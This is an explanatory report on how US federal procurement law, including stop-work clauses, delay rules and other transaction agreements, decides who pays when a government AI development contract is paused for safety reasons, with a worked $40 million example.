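# Stop-Work Orders and Safety Pauses in Government AI Development Contracts

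## Who bears the cost when government work is late

Governments hire private developers to build AI systems, usually under contracts that set a price and a delivery date. Sometimes the government or the developer comes to think that the work is unsafe and wants to halt or slow it. For instance, a test may have shown that a half-trained model is far better at breaking into computer networks than anyone had planned for. Such a halt or slowdown is called a safety pause. It is expensive because the developer keeps paying its engineers and renting its computers, and it leaves less time to finish the work before the delivery date.

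Contract law determines who bears that lost time and money. The rules are most developed in the United States, where the federal government spent over $750 billion on procurement contracts in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026). These rules are much older than modern AI, and no court or board of contract appeals appears to have ruled on an AI safety pause yet. The answers therefore come from standard clauses and from disputes over other kinds of work, many of them about construction.

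### Price, date and contract type

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses for agencies to use in their contracts. The contract sets out what the developer must deliver, by when and for how much. On the government's side, the contracting officer has the authority to sign the contract, change it, stop the work and terminate it. The agency's engineers and program managers normally lack that authority, though they may talk to the developer every day. If one of them suggests that the team hold off for a while, that remark alone does not change the delivery date.

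The contracting officer also chooses the type of contract, generally after negotiating with the company, and the type determines who pays if the work costs more than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the government pays a set price, and the developer keeps any savings and covers any overrun. In a Congressional Research Service example, an agency agrees to pay $100 million for new cybersecurity software. A contractor that spends $90 million makes a $10 million profit, and one that spends more than $100 million makes a loss. Under the July 2026 text of Part 16, on the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* pages, a firm fixed price does not change because of the contractor's experience in doing the work. However, some contracts contain clauses that allow an equitable adjustment, a change in price, schedule or both to reflect how a government act affected the work. Much of the argument over a safety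 pause is about whether one of those clauses applies.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the developer's allowable costs, usually plus a fee. In another of the Congressional Research Service's examples, an agency orders research on a missile detection system at an estimated cost of $10 million and a fixed fee of $2 million. If the work costs more than estimated, the government pays the extra allowable costs and the fee stays at $2 million. A pause under such a contract would mostly increase what the government pays. The developer would still carry some risk, because the contract sets a cost ceiling and the developer exceeds it at its own expense unless the contracting officer approves.

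Some contract types fall in between. In a fixed-price incentive contract, the government and the contractor share savings and overruns by a formula. In a level-of-effort contract, the government pays a fixed sum for a stated amount of work over a stated period, whatever the results. This suits a study better than a product with a delivery date.

Large companies have lost money on fixed-price development work before. In a 2024 earnings call that the Congressional Research Service cites, Boeing named its fixed-price development programs as a source of cost pressure, with growing losses on a training jet and a tanker aircraft. A fixed price also leaves the government with some risk, because if the contractor cannot deliver, the agency goes without what it needed.

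### The three-way rule on delay

A developer that delivers late faces a further question, which is whether the lateness counts against it. The basic rule turns on the cause.

| Cause of the delay | More time? | More money? | Can the government terminate for default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | Usually | Usually | Not for that delay |
| Nobody's fault: beyond the developer's control and without its fault or negligence | Yes | No | Not for that delay |
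| The developer's responsibility | No | No | Yes |

Termination for default means ending the contract because the developer has failed or is failing to perform. The government can then charge the developer the extra amount it pays a replacement supplier.

Lawyers call a delay "excusable" if the contractor gets more time for it and "compensable" if the contractor also gets money. *Proving the Elements of a Constructive Acceleration Claim*, from Florida Construction Legal Updates, quotes the Court of Federal Claims, which hears many federal contract disputes, as sorting delays into three categories on this basis. The law firm Cohen Seglias divides excusable delays the same way. The table matters most under a fixed-price contract, where "time only" means that the developer may deliver late without penalty but pays for the idle weeks itself. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government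 may still pay for those weeks as allowable costs.

The table is less reliable when a delay has more than one cause, as real delays often do. Florida Construction Legal Updates quotes a court's general rule that when both sides contribute to a delay, neither can recover damages unless the evidence clearly separates each side's share. The developer may still get extra time. The law firm Seyfarth explains that in construction cases, a simultaneous delay by both parties earns the contractor an extension without money, which is enough to defeat a default termination for lateness. Outside construction, however, Seyfarth finds that board decisions sometimes suggest the excuse must be the sole cause of the delay. This stricter approach is a concern for AI developers because a safety pause may not fully excuse a company that was already three weeks behind when the pause began.

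Courts also look at each delay on its own. *Hawaiian Dredging Construction Company, Inc. v. US* (Prost, 2025) involved two sets of delays. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in these disputes, agreed with the lower court that the contractor had not alleged enough facts to show excusable delay in building a retaining wall. It disagreed with the lower court about the delays the contractor blamed on the government. A developer with a troubled schedule should expect the same treatment and will need records that tie specific weeks to their causes.

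### Who decides on the pause

Where a safety pause falls in the table depends a good deal on who decides it.

When the government orders a pause, the contracting officer normally issues a stop-work order, which is a written order under a specific clause that halts all or part of the work for a limited time. Because the government caused the delay, the developer can ordinarily expect extra time and money unless its own failings led to the order.

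A law or a regulator might compel the pause, as when a new statute forbids training a certain kind of model without a license. The contracting officer may have had no part in the decision. This kind of pause most resembles a delay that is nobody's fault, for which the developer gets more time but no more money. However, a developer that broke the regulator's rules will struggle to argue that it was blameless.

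A company that pauses its own project, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, has no customer's delivery date to miss. But when a developer chooses to pause work under a government contract, the starting assumption is that it is responsible for the delay. It will probably argue that the danger was outside its control and that no responsible company would have continued. It is hard to say whether that argument would succeed.

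The same danger, found on the same day, could lead to any of these pauses. Who pays could depend on the type of pause, even though the engineering would be identical.

AI development is also hard to fit to fixed dates. A developer cannot know before a training run how capable or reliable the model will be, and some tests for dangerous abilities are informative only when the model is nearly finished and the delivery date is close. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they prefer flexible, iterative contracts to fixed requirements. This is one reason Bowne favors other transaction agreements, which are negotiated deals to which most FAR clauses do not automatically apply.

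### Fixed prices become the default

Federal policy has since moved toward fixed prices. On 30 April 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), which makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based considerations the default method of procurement. The stated aim is to control costs, and the order cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024. A contracting officer who wants another type of contract must now justify it in writing to the head of the agency. Above a certain value the agency head, or a non-career official to whom the head delegates the job, must approve it. The thresholds are:

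- $100 million for the Department of Defense
- $35 million for NASA
- $25 million for the Department of Homeland Security
- $10 million for every other agency

The order also told each agency to try to renegotiate its ten largest contracts of other types toward fixed prices, within 90 days.

The FAR Council, the body of agencies that maintains the FAR, added the policy to its model text on 1 July 2026 (*FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52*, 2026). Fixed-price types are now "default and preferred", and a contracting officer who cannot fix the price of a whole contract must consider fixing part of it. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) told agencies to apply the approval requirement to solicitations issued from 15 July 2026. The requirement also covers existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run on that date, for which agencies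 should complete the justification by 15 July 2027. Level-of-effort contracts, one of the easier ways to pay for open-ended work, also need approval, even though their price is fixed.

Research and development contracts are an important exception. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, they need no approval from the agency head, and the order excludes them from the renegotiation drive. A contract to train a new kind of model may well qualify. A contract to adapt a model that the company already sells may count as a purchase of a commercial product or service, and the FAR does not allow cost-reimbursement contracts for those. Which rules apply may therefore depend heavily on how the agency describes the work before it asks for bids.

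Even a research contract that doesn't need approval is subject to the general preference for fixed prices, and the contracting officer must still record why another type is appropriate. Under the same text, contracting officers are to consider other types when they have no reasonable basis for a firm price, and uncertainty about cost is one of the accepted grounds for cost reimbursement. But the paperwork requirements now favor fixed prices. When a contract moves from cost reimbursement to a fixed price, the developer bears the cost of idle weeks instead of the government, unless a clause shifts that cost back.

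### The FAR overhaul

These changes are part of a larger rewrite of the FAR, which President Trump ordered in April 2025 to limit the rules to those required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The FAR Council first posted model text, which agencies adopted through class deviations, instructions to use the new wording in place of the codified regulation. The Department of Defense, for example, told its contracting officers to use the new Part 16 from 16 March 2026. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, followed. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, counted four proposed rules on 23 June 2026 out of a planned twelve, including revisions to the parts on disputes and termination. Four more followed on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). One of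 these would write the fixed-price default into the codified FAR (ExecutiveGov, *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*, 2026). On 9 November Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget, described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed" (MeriTalk, *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*, 2026). No final overhaul rule appears to have come out by early December 2026. The final rule that the FAR Council published in March (Federal Register, 2026) came three months before the first overhaul proposal. For now, the new wording takes effect through the deviations, so the codified FAR may differ from the text in a developer's contract.

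### An invented example

In a hypothetical contract, a federal agency agrees to pay a developer a fixed $40 million to train a model and deliver it by 30 September 2027. The developer has already received $10 million in progress payments, which the government makes while work is under way. On 1 March 2027 the work stops because of a safety concern, and resumes ten weeks later, on 10 May. During the pause, the developer's standing costs, such as idle staff and reserved computing, are $300,000 a week, or $3 million in total.

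Suppose the developer cannot make up any lost time and finishes the model on 9 December 2027. If the government caused the pause, the developer would usually get the later delivery date and could seek the $3 million. If the pause was nobody's fault, the developer would get the later date but absorb the $3 million, which is 7.5 percent of the contract price and might be most of its profit. If the developer was responsible for the pause, it would absorb the $3 million and the delivery date would stay at 30 September. The developer would then be in default from 1 October, with the model still ten weeks from completion, and the contracting officer could consider ending the contract.

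## Finding the terms that govern an AI contract

The $40 million example above assumed that the usual rule on delay applied. To find out whether it does, a developer has to check what it signed, starting with the instrument, or type of legal agreement. Two companies could train the same model for the same agency and halt for the same reason, yet one might have a right to extra time that the other never negotiated.

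The ninth character of a Defense Department award number helps identify the type of agreement. It is a C for an ordinary stand-alone contract. According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), it is a 3 for a research other transaction agreement and a 9 for a prototype or production one. It is a 9 in *HQ08832590012*, HigherGov's database entry for OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

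For contracts under the FAR, the clause numbers show which rules apply. The table uses the codified FAR. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which appears in four of the table's rows, a claim goes first to the contracting officer and then, on appeal, to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

| Instrument | Is there a stop-work clause? | Which clause excuses delay? | What does a default cost the developer? | Where do disputes go? |
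|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price supply or service | If the contract includes 52.242-15 | 52.249-8, paragraph (c) | Excess reprocurement costs | Contract Disputes Act process |
| Fixed-price research and development | If the contract includes 52.242-15 | 52.249-9, paragraph (c) | The extra cost of similar work from someone else | Contract Disputes Act process |
| Cost-reimbursement | If the contract includes 52.242-15 with its Alternate I | 52.249-14 | Usually part of the fee; 52.249-6 still pays allowable costs | Contract Disputes Act process |
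| Commercial | Not in 52.212-4, though the parties can add one | 52.212-4, paragraph (f) | No payment for work the government has not accepted, plus possible damages | Contract Disputes Act process |
| Other transaction agreement | Only if negotiated | Whatever the parties negotiated | Whatever the parties negotiated | The agreement's own process; failing that, probably the Court of Federal Claims |

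The stop-work clause is optional even in the contracts that commonly have it, so a developer should look for it by number. Its absence matters most in a commercial contract, because 52.212-4 requires both sides to agree in writing to any change in the terms. An agency can therefore halt the work only if the contract has an added clause allowing it, the developer consents, or the agency terminates the contract.

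Because of the FAR overhaul, a clause's wording can change while its number stays the same. The contract should list a date beside each clause, and the word "DEVIATION" where the agency has departed from the codified text.

### Other transaction agreements

The name "other transaction" comes from statutes that let agencies enter into transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Congress gave NASA the first such authority in 1958 and gave the Department of Defense one for research in 1989. The agreements are still legally binding contracts, as the Department points out in its list of common myths, but the FAR does not govern them because they are not procurement contracts.

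The authority that matters most for military AI is section 4022 of title 10 of the United States Code (10 U.S.C. 4022), which covers prototypes. The project must be directly relevant to making military personnel more effective or to improving the systems they use. "Prototype" has a broad meaning here. It includes a proof of concept, agile software development and a new military use of commercial technology, so adapting an existing language model could qualify. The agreement must also meet at least one of four conditions:

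- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Parties other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

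A nontraditional defense contractor can be a very large company, as long as it performed no defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards in the year before the solicitation. OpenAI's entry in HigherGov lists it as a large business and also records significant nontraditional participation. Section 4022 also allows a follow-on production award without a new competition if the department chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds.

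FAR clauses apply to other transaction agreements only if the parties write them in. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), a set of training slides from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lists rules that otherwise do not apply, including the FAR's termination and changes clauses and the Contract Disputes Act. General laws, such as those on false claims and export control, still apply. The slides also note that no body of commercial law fills gaps in these agreements the way the Uniform Commercial Code does for private sales of goods in the United States.

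Omitting a term on delay is riskier in an other transaction agreement than in a FAR contract, where a standard clause usually covers it. If an other transaction agreement has no such term, a court would have to apply general contract principles, and the two sides would be arguing about the rule as well as the facts. They can avoid this by copying in a FAR clause on delay, which then binds them because they agreed to it. Copying the disputes clause is less reliable, because parties cannot give a court or board jurisdiction by agreement.

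### What the Pentagon advises on stopping and ending the work

An agreements officer signs and manages an other transaction agreement for the government. The officer need not be a contracting officer, but can bind the government only within the limits of a written appointment. The Department of Defense tells agreements officers not to simply copy old agreements or templates, so one developer's terms are weak evidence of another's.

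The department recommends that the agreement state when each party may end the work, how much notice it must give and how to calculate any payment. It also recommends giving the government a right to terminate if funding runs short. Its guide gives two examples of when a developer might also seek a right to terminate: the technology turns out to have too little commercial value to justify further investment, or the government fails to act in time. Neither example involves danger, but the advice does not prevent a developer from asking for a right to terminate on safety grounds.

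The department's list of terms to negotiate has no entry for stopping work. The closest is its advice on unilateral changes, which the government can make without the developer's consent. An agency that wants this power should consider settling in advance whether the developer gets paid for the change, how it requests payment and how the parties resolve disagreements. Such a term could cover an order to stop for ten weeks. Without one, an agency might have no clear right to pause the project, even if it has a clear right to end it.

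The department also suggests that an agreement with termination rights might require a developer that leaves to return the government's investment or hand over technical data and software created during the project. Depending on the wording, a company that left because it thought a half-trained model was dangerous might have to hand over that model.

No statute sets out a process for disputes over performance. The department advises agreements officers to consult lawyers about terms that escalate a disagreement through each side's management before anyone sues, with deadlines for raising a problem and for responding. A developer that raises a problem late may lose some of its defenses if the agreement provides for that. These deadlines could be much shorter than those in a FAR contract.

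### How milestone payments limit the loss

Many of these agreements pay a fixed sum each time the developer reaches a milestone, such as a working demonstration or a completed test. The Department of Defense explains that when the developer misses a milestone, managers have to examine the project and decide what to do about the payment. Milestones can be conditional, or options that become part of the agreement only when the government exercises and funds them.

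Suppose the $40 million project from the earlier example were an other transaction agreement with eight milestones of $5 million each. The developer has completed two milestones, received $10 million, and spent $4 million on the third when a safety problem ends the project for good. If the agreement covers only completed milestones, the developer loses the $4 million. If it covers costs up to the date of termination, the agency pays the $4 million as well. The guide mentions both methods, along with payment by percentage of completion.

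In each case the parties are disputing one milestone rather than the whole $40 million. A developer that defaults under 52.249-8 could also have to pay for its replacement, whereas the parties to an other transaction agreement can exclude that remedy.

Milestones help less in a temporary pause. If the work stops for ten weeks and then resumes, the third milestone is still worth $5 million, and the developer absorbs its $3 million in standing costs unless another term shifts them.

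Civilian agencies use the same structure. The Energy Department has a model agreement for its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The July revision, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* (2026), contains a schedule of payable milestones. Under the model agreement, the awardee must also provide any share of the cost assigned to each milestone. A developer that contributes its own money has more to lose from a halt, because the government was never going to reimburse that part of the spending.

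### Rapid growth and poor records

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's use of these agreements in September 2025. Its report, *Other Transaction Agreements*, found that the Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through them for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2024, about ten times the $1.8 billion of fiscal year 2016. Prototypes accounted for 90 percent of the total over the four years to 2024.

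In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transaction agreements the default for projects on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, and an April executive order gave them a general preference in defense purchasing. JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5* reports that a November memorandum signaled the department would soon require them, or other methods outside the FAR, whenever feasible. More military AI work is therefore likely to fall outside the standard clauses.

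GAO found that the department had no systematic way to track which prototypes led to standard production contracts. For fiscal year 2023, the department reported what appeared to be 48 such contracts, but only seven were. Most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request. GAO made two recommendations, including a system for tracking these contracts, and the department agreed with both.

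GAO also looked at 18 weapon projects that began under prototype agreements. Ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts for further development and then production, partly because officials wanted to see more of the contractor's costs. When an AI developer makes the same move, the rules on pausing change. A negotiated right to stop carries over only if the new contract repeats it, and the Contract Disputes Act begins to apply.

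The Army halted one of the 18 projects, an attempt to extend the range of a self-propelled howitzer, after finding that the upgraded turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. It paused testing in December 2022 and ended the prototype effort. GAO attributes this mainly to immature technology, not to the type of agreement.

About half of the prototype money went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a separate organization usually manages. That organization may hold the base agreement, with individual projects added under it. A developer that joins through a consortium should expect to read both that agreement and its own project award.

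### The 2025 frontier AI agreements

The best-known AI examples are four prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the group in July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million for each company (Washington Technology, *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, 2025). OpenAI's agreement had started on 16 June.

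The department's announcement, which HigherGov reproduces, describes OpenAI's agreement as a fixed-amount prototype deal worth $200 million. At signing, the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998, about 1 percent of that ceiling. The database entry still showed about $2 million on 31 March 2026, after a change that had raised the recorded value by one dollar. Public records may not include money committed for classified work. A developer that reserves computing based on the ceiling still takes a risk, because if the work stops it may recover only what the agency has funded.

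The agreement originally ran for one year, to 15 June 2026, but the parties later extended it to 15 June 2027. The extra year would make a short pause easier to accommodate if the individual milestone dates also moved.

In September 2026, after the news outlet The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and to take part in simulated exercises.

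The most relevant term for a safety pause is a scheduled series of "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of future models. The Pentagon said the exercises were meant to avoid strategic surprise and mitigate the risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The exercises could still produce an early written warning that a model is becoming dangerous, but the article quotes no term that allows either side to stop work in response to such a warning.

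The redactions cover some of the places where such a term might appear. The government blacked out its descriptions of deliverables added in later amendments, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out all of a section titled "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which extended the work to classified networks. That section might specify who can halt the system. The released papers for Google and xAI have no section with that title, though The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. OpenAI has published some of its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), where it promises to keep security-cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Their involvement could help to spot a problem, but it does not in itself give them a right to stop the work.

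Neither of The Intercept's two articles on the papers describes a term on termination, suspension or delay, so the reporting does not show who would pay for a safety pause under any of the four agreements.

Which text OpenAI signed is also disputed. The second article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, concerns a modification numbered P00003. The released copy called for OpenAI to test and refine models with "minimal refusal rates", which seldom turn down a request. Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

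OpenAI says the released copy was an early draft, and that the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the copy was the signed version, withdrew that statement hours later, and said days afterward that the copy was not final. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

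The difference could matter a great deal in a safety dispute. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model and responds by making it refuse more requests. The developer might be failing to deliver what it promised under the wording in the released copy, but might be doing nothing wrong under a text without that phrase.

### The order in which to read a contract

A developer should first make sure it has the signed instrument and every later modification. A subcontractor's instrument is its subcontract with the company above it, and the government's clauses apply to the subcontractor only to the extent that the subcontract passes them down.

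The next step is to find the incorporated clauses on stopping work, excusable delay, default and disputes. A FAR contract often lists a clause only by number, title and date, and the listing has the same force as the full text. Courts sometimes read a missing clause into a contract when the regulations made it mandatory, but they are unlikely to do so for an optional clause such as 52.242-15.

The special terms are those the parties wrote for this contract. Many federal contracts put them in Section H, but a safety test or an acceptance condition may appear in the statement of work, a milestone schedule or an attachment. The developer should check all of these for terms that require it to test before continuing or that fix a date regardless of the test result.

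Those two kinds of term can conflict, so the next thing to check is the order of precedence. Under the standard clause for negotiated contracts, 52.215-8, the schedule ranks first and the specifications rank last. If the schedule requires delivery on 30 September and a specification requires a safety test that cannot finish until November, the September date would probably prevail. An other transaction agreement has a ranking only if the parties wrote one into it.

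The developer's license terms come last in the reading order, but they can outrank other contract terms. In the codified version of 52.212-4, a software license attached as an addendum ranks below the paragraph on disputes but above the paragraphs on excusable delay and termination. A license term on suspending the service could therefore override the standard delay rule, unless a federal rule that displaces certain vendor terms applies.

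OpenAI's terms for federal sales through the reseller Carahsoft, for example, allow OpenAI to update its services. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, the customer has five business days to choose to terminate, on 30 days' written notice. Such a term suits a subscription, such as the ChatGPT access that the General Services Administration (GSA) began offering to agencies on new terms in September 2026, with its own AI conditions attached. It is a poor fit for a contract to train a new model, because there is no service to update before delivery. The developer would have to look to the contract's delay clause instead.

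## When the government orders the work to stop

The standard clause for halting work, *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (1989), suits a short safety pause quite well but is a poor fit for a long one, because the government can keep the work halted for only 90 days.

### How a stop-work order works

The contracting officer must label the written order as a stop-work order under this clause. The developer must comply as soon as it receives the order and take all reasonable steps to minimize the costs of the halted work.

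The order can last up to 90 days from delivery, though a contract may set a shorter period. Both sides must agree to any extension. Before the time runs out, the contracting officer must either cancel the order or terminate the halted work.

If the government cancels the stop-work order, the developer resumes work. If the order made the work take longer or cost more, the contracting officer must make an equitable adjustment to the schedule, the price or both. The developer must assert its right to the adjustment, normally within 30 days after the stoppage ends. If the government instead terminates the work, even for default, the developer still recovers the reasonable costs of the stoppage.

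Cost-reimbursement contracts use a variant called Alternate I, which allows changes to the estimated cost and the fee instead of the price. If a stop adds $3 million in idle costs and the estimated cost stays the same, the developer will reach the contract's cost ceiling with $3 million of work still to do.

The clause does not list acceptable reasons for a stop. The guidance for contracting officers in FAR Subpart 42.13 gives three examples: advances in the state of the art, production or engineering breakthroughs, and the realignment of programs. Safety is not among them, but they are only examples, and a model that is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks is arguably an advance in the state of the art.

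Under the same guidance, a contracting officer should generally issue an order only while the government is making a decision, and only if a supplemental agreement with the developer is not feasible. Someone above the contracting officer must approve the order, so if a test result alarms an agency's engineers on a Friday night, a valid order might not arrive until the following week. If both sides want a pause, an agreement may be better because it can set the new delivery date and a weekly payment in advance, and can allow the pause to last longer than 90 days.

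The FAR overhaul moved this guidance to Subpart 42.10 and barely changed it. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42*, Koses (2025) told GSA's contracting staff to follow the new version from 3 November 2025 and did not change the stop-work clause itself.

### When the 90 days run out

If the contracting officer does nothing, the order expires and the developer must resume work. The clause has no exception for an unresolved danger. For example, an agency could halt a training run on 1 March because it fears what the model can do. If it failed to reach a decision by 30 May, the developer would have to resume training.

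The contracting officer can ask for an extension, but the developer may refuse or attach conditions, such as monthly payments for the extra time. Without an agreement, the government must either terminate the work or let it resume. It is unclear whether the contracting officer could issue a second order for the same work. The clause allows an order "at any time", but a second order would let the government extend the stoppage even if the developer had refused an extension.

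A developer should therefore ask for a decision well before the last day. In an early 2025 guide, Panichelli, a lawyer at McCarter & English, points out that contractors have to return to work promptly when an order expires or is canceled. A company that has sent its engineers to other projects could miss its restart date while it waits for instructions. If a company thinks restarting would be dangerous, it is in a harder position, because the expired order no longer excuses it from working.

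### Two less generous clauses

Two other standard clauses can entitle a contractor to payment for a delay that the government causes. *52.242-14 Suspension of Work* (1984) applies to construction and design contracts, and *52.242-17 Government Delay of Work* (1984) covers delays that nobody formally ordered.

| | Stop-Work Order (52.242-15) | Suspension of Work (52.242-14) | Government Delay of Work (52.242-17) |
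|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it found? | Negotiated supply, service and research contracts, at the agency's option | Fixed-price construction and design contracts | Fixed-price supply contracts; optional for services and commercial products |
| What triggers payment? | A written order under the clause | An unreasonably long delay from the contracting officer's act or failure to act | An act of the contracting officer that the contract does not authorize, or a failure to act in time |
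| Does it cover added costs? | Yes | Yes, for the unreasonable part of the delay | Yes |
| Does it cover profit on those costs? | Normally | No | No |
| Does it give more time? | Yes | Not in the clause itself | Yes |

Contractors can normally recover profit under 52.242-15 because an equitable adjustment usually includes a reasonable profit on the added costs, and the clause does not exclude it. The other two clauses expressly exclude profit.

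The Suspension of Work clause could matter to an AI project if the agency is also building a data center. The builder can get an adjustment only if the suspension lasts for an unreasonable time, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025). The agency could halt construction for a few weeks and owe the builder nothing under that clause. A developer training a model for the same agency under 52.242-15 could claim its added costs from the first day of a stop-work order.

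Both of the less generous clauses also deny payment to the extent that another cause, including the developer's own fault, would have delayed the work anyway. The stop-work clause has no such exclusion, but the developer must still show that the order caused the extra time and cost. If the developer's carelessness led to the order, the government will probably argue that the developer caused its own loss. Some contracts contain a separate safety clause that denies any compensation for a stop.

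### Informal halts

Many halts start without a stop-work order. An agency official might phone the team and ask it to delay the next training run until someone has looked at the latest test results. Or the contract might require final tests at a secure government laboratory that isn't ready on time.

If the contract includes the Government Delay of Work clause, it may cover both situations. The laboratory's lateness could count as a failure to act within the time the contract sets, or within a reasonable time if it sets none. A phone call from the contracting officer could count as an act the contract does not authorize. The developer would then get more time and recover its added costs, but not profit.

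However, the clause covers only what the contracting officer does or fails to do. If the caller was a program manager, the government may argue that the developer chose to pause and must still deliver the model on the original date. The contract may also lack the clause, which is mandatory only in fixed-price contracts for noncommercial supplies. The rule on when to use it does not mention research and development.

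The developer should therefore ask for a written order as soon as it gets an informal request. It can email the contracting officer, repeat what the official said and ask whether the government wants the work stopped under 52.242-15. A written order removes any doubt about authority, starts the 90-day period and allows the developer to claim profit. Even if the contracting officer never replies, the email serves as the dated written notice the developer needs for a claim under the Government Delay of Work clause. A contracting officer who knows of an unordered delay covered by that clause must also act to end it, or take other appropriate action, as soon as practicable.

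In the $40 million example, the standing costs of a ten-week pause came to $3 million. If a reasonable profit were 10 percent, a written order would be worth $300,000 more to the developer than an informal halt by the contracting officer. If a program manager had asked for the pause, the developer might lose all $3.3 million and miss its delivery date.

An agency can also halt work by not adding money to a contract it funds in installments. King & Spalding's *Tools of the Trade* (2025) explains that a developer under a limitation-of-funds clause has no duty to continue once it reaches the funding limit. It can continue at its own risk, but it should not expect the government to add the money later.

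### What an AI developer has to stop

A stop-work order can halt "all, or any part" of the work, and an AI project has several parts that can stop separately. The developer may be training a new model, evaluating an earlier version, hosting another version for agency users, and paying researchers to plan the next stage.

An order to stop all work could defeat its own purpose. If the government wants to know whether a half-trained model is dangerous, someone has to keep testing it. Someone also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could copy them during the pause. A developer that continues either task under such an order may struggle to get paid for it.

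A narrower order can be unclear too. If the contracting officer writes "stop training", the order might or might not forbid safety tests that briefly train the model further to find out what it could do in the wrong hands.

The guidance offers a way to settle these questions. The order should describe the work to suspend, explain what to do about subcontracts and new purchases, and suggest ways to limit costs. The contracting officer should then promptly discuss it with the developer and change it if necessary. The developer could use that discussion to ask for terms such as these:

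- It may save the current state of the model before it shuts down the training run, so that it can later resume from the same point.
- Safety tests continue, including any extra training they need.
- The weights stay in secure storage at the government's expense.
- Agency users either keep or lose access to the hosted version, and the order specifies which.
- A named group of engineers remains available for the restart.

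When an order halts only part of the work, the developer must continue the rest. Panichelli advises contractors to alert the agency as soon as possible if the partial stop makes the remaining work impossible, and to give notice if it makes that work slower or more expensive. For instance, an evaluation team may run out of new versions to test two weeks after training stops. The developer should report this then, without waiting for the order to end.

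### Keeping the costs down

Suppose the developer's standing costs of $300,000 a week are $200,000 for reserved computing and $100,000 for specialist staff. Neither cost stops automatically when the work does. The cloud provider charges for the reserved chips whether or not anyone uses them, and if the developer lays off its engineers for ten weeks, they may not come back.

The developer has to take reasonable steps to reduce both costs. It could resell the reserved computing capacity, use it for another project, or ask the cloud provider to postpone the reservation. If it trains its own commercial model on the idle chips, it should leave their cost out of its claim. It could also move some engineers to other paid work. If the developer could easily have moved half of the staff but did not, the government could argue that $50,000 a week was avoidable and refuse $500,000 of the claim.

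However, the developer also has to be ready to resume work, so the cheapest option during the pause may be a poor one overall. Giving up the chips could save $2 million over ten weeks but add four months to the project if no others are available. The developer should write down this comparison when it decides, because a contracting officer may question the choice a year later.

It is uncertain how a tribunal would treat reserved computing. The nearest comparison is in the rules on termination. Forvis Mazars' *FAQs on Stop Work Orders & Terminations for Convenience Under Trump Administration* (2025) lists rent on unexpired leases and other expenses that continue after a termination among the costs those rules cover. A fixed-term reservation of chips looks much like a lease, which should help a developer that could not cancel it.

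Subcontractors add to the cost of a stoppage. A cloud provider or an outside testing firm may charge for standing by, and whether the developer can suspend those services depends on the subcontract. Subcontractors cannot claim directly from the government, so they have to claim their costs through the developer.

Panichelli and Forvis Mazars both recommend recording the costs of the stop in separate accounts from the first day. According to Forvis Mazars, a contracting officer is very likely to reject an adjustment request that lacks detailed costs and supporting documents. Even a good request may take years to settle, and the developer has to finance the $3 million in the meantime.

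### The ten-week order

In the example, the contracting officer delivers a written order on 1 March 2027 and cancels it on 10 May, 70 days later. The developer meets the deadline for asserting its right to an adjustment and shows that the order caused the whole delay. The delivery date moves from 30 September to 9 December. Adding the $3 million and a 10 percent profit on it raises the price from $40 million to $43.3 million.

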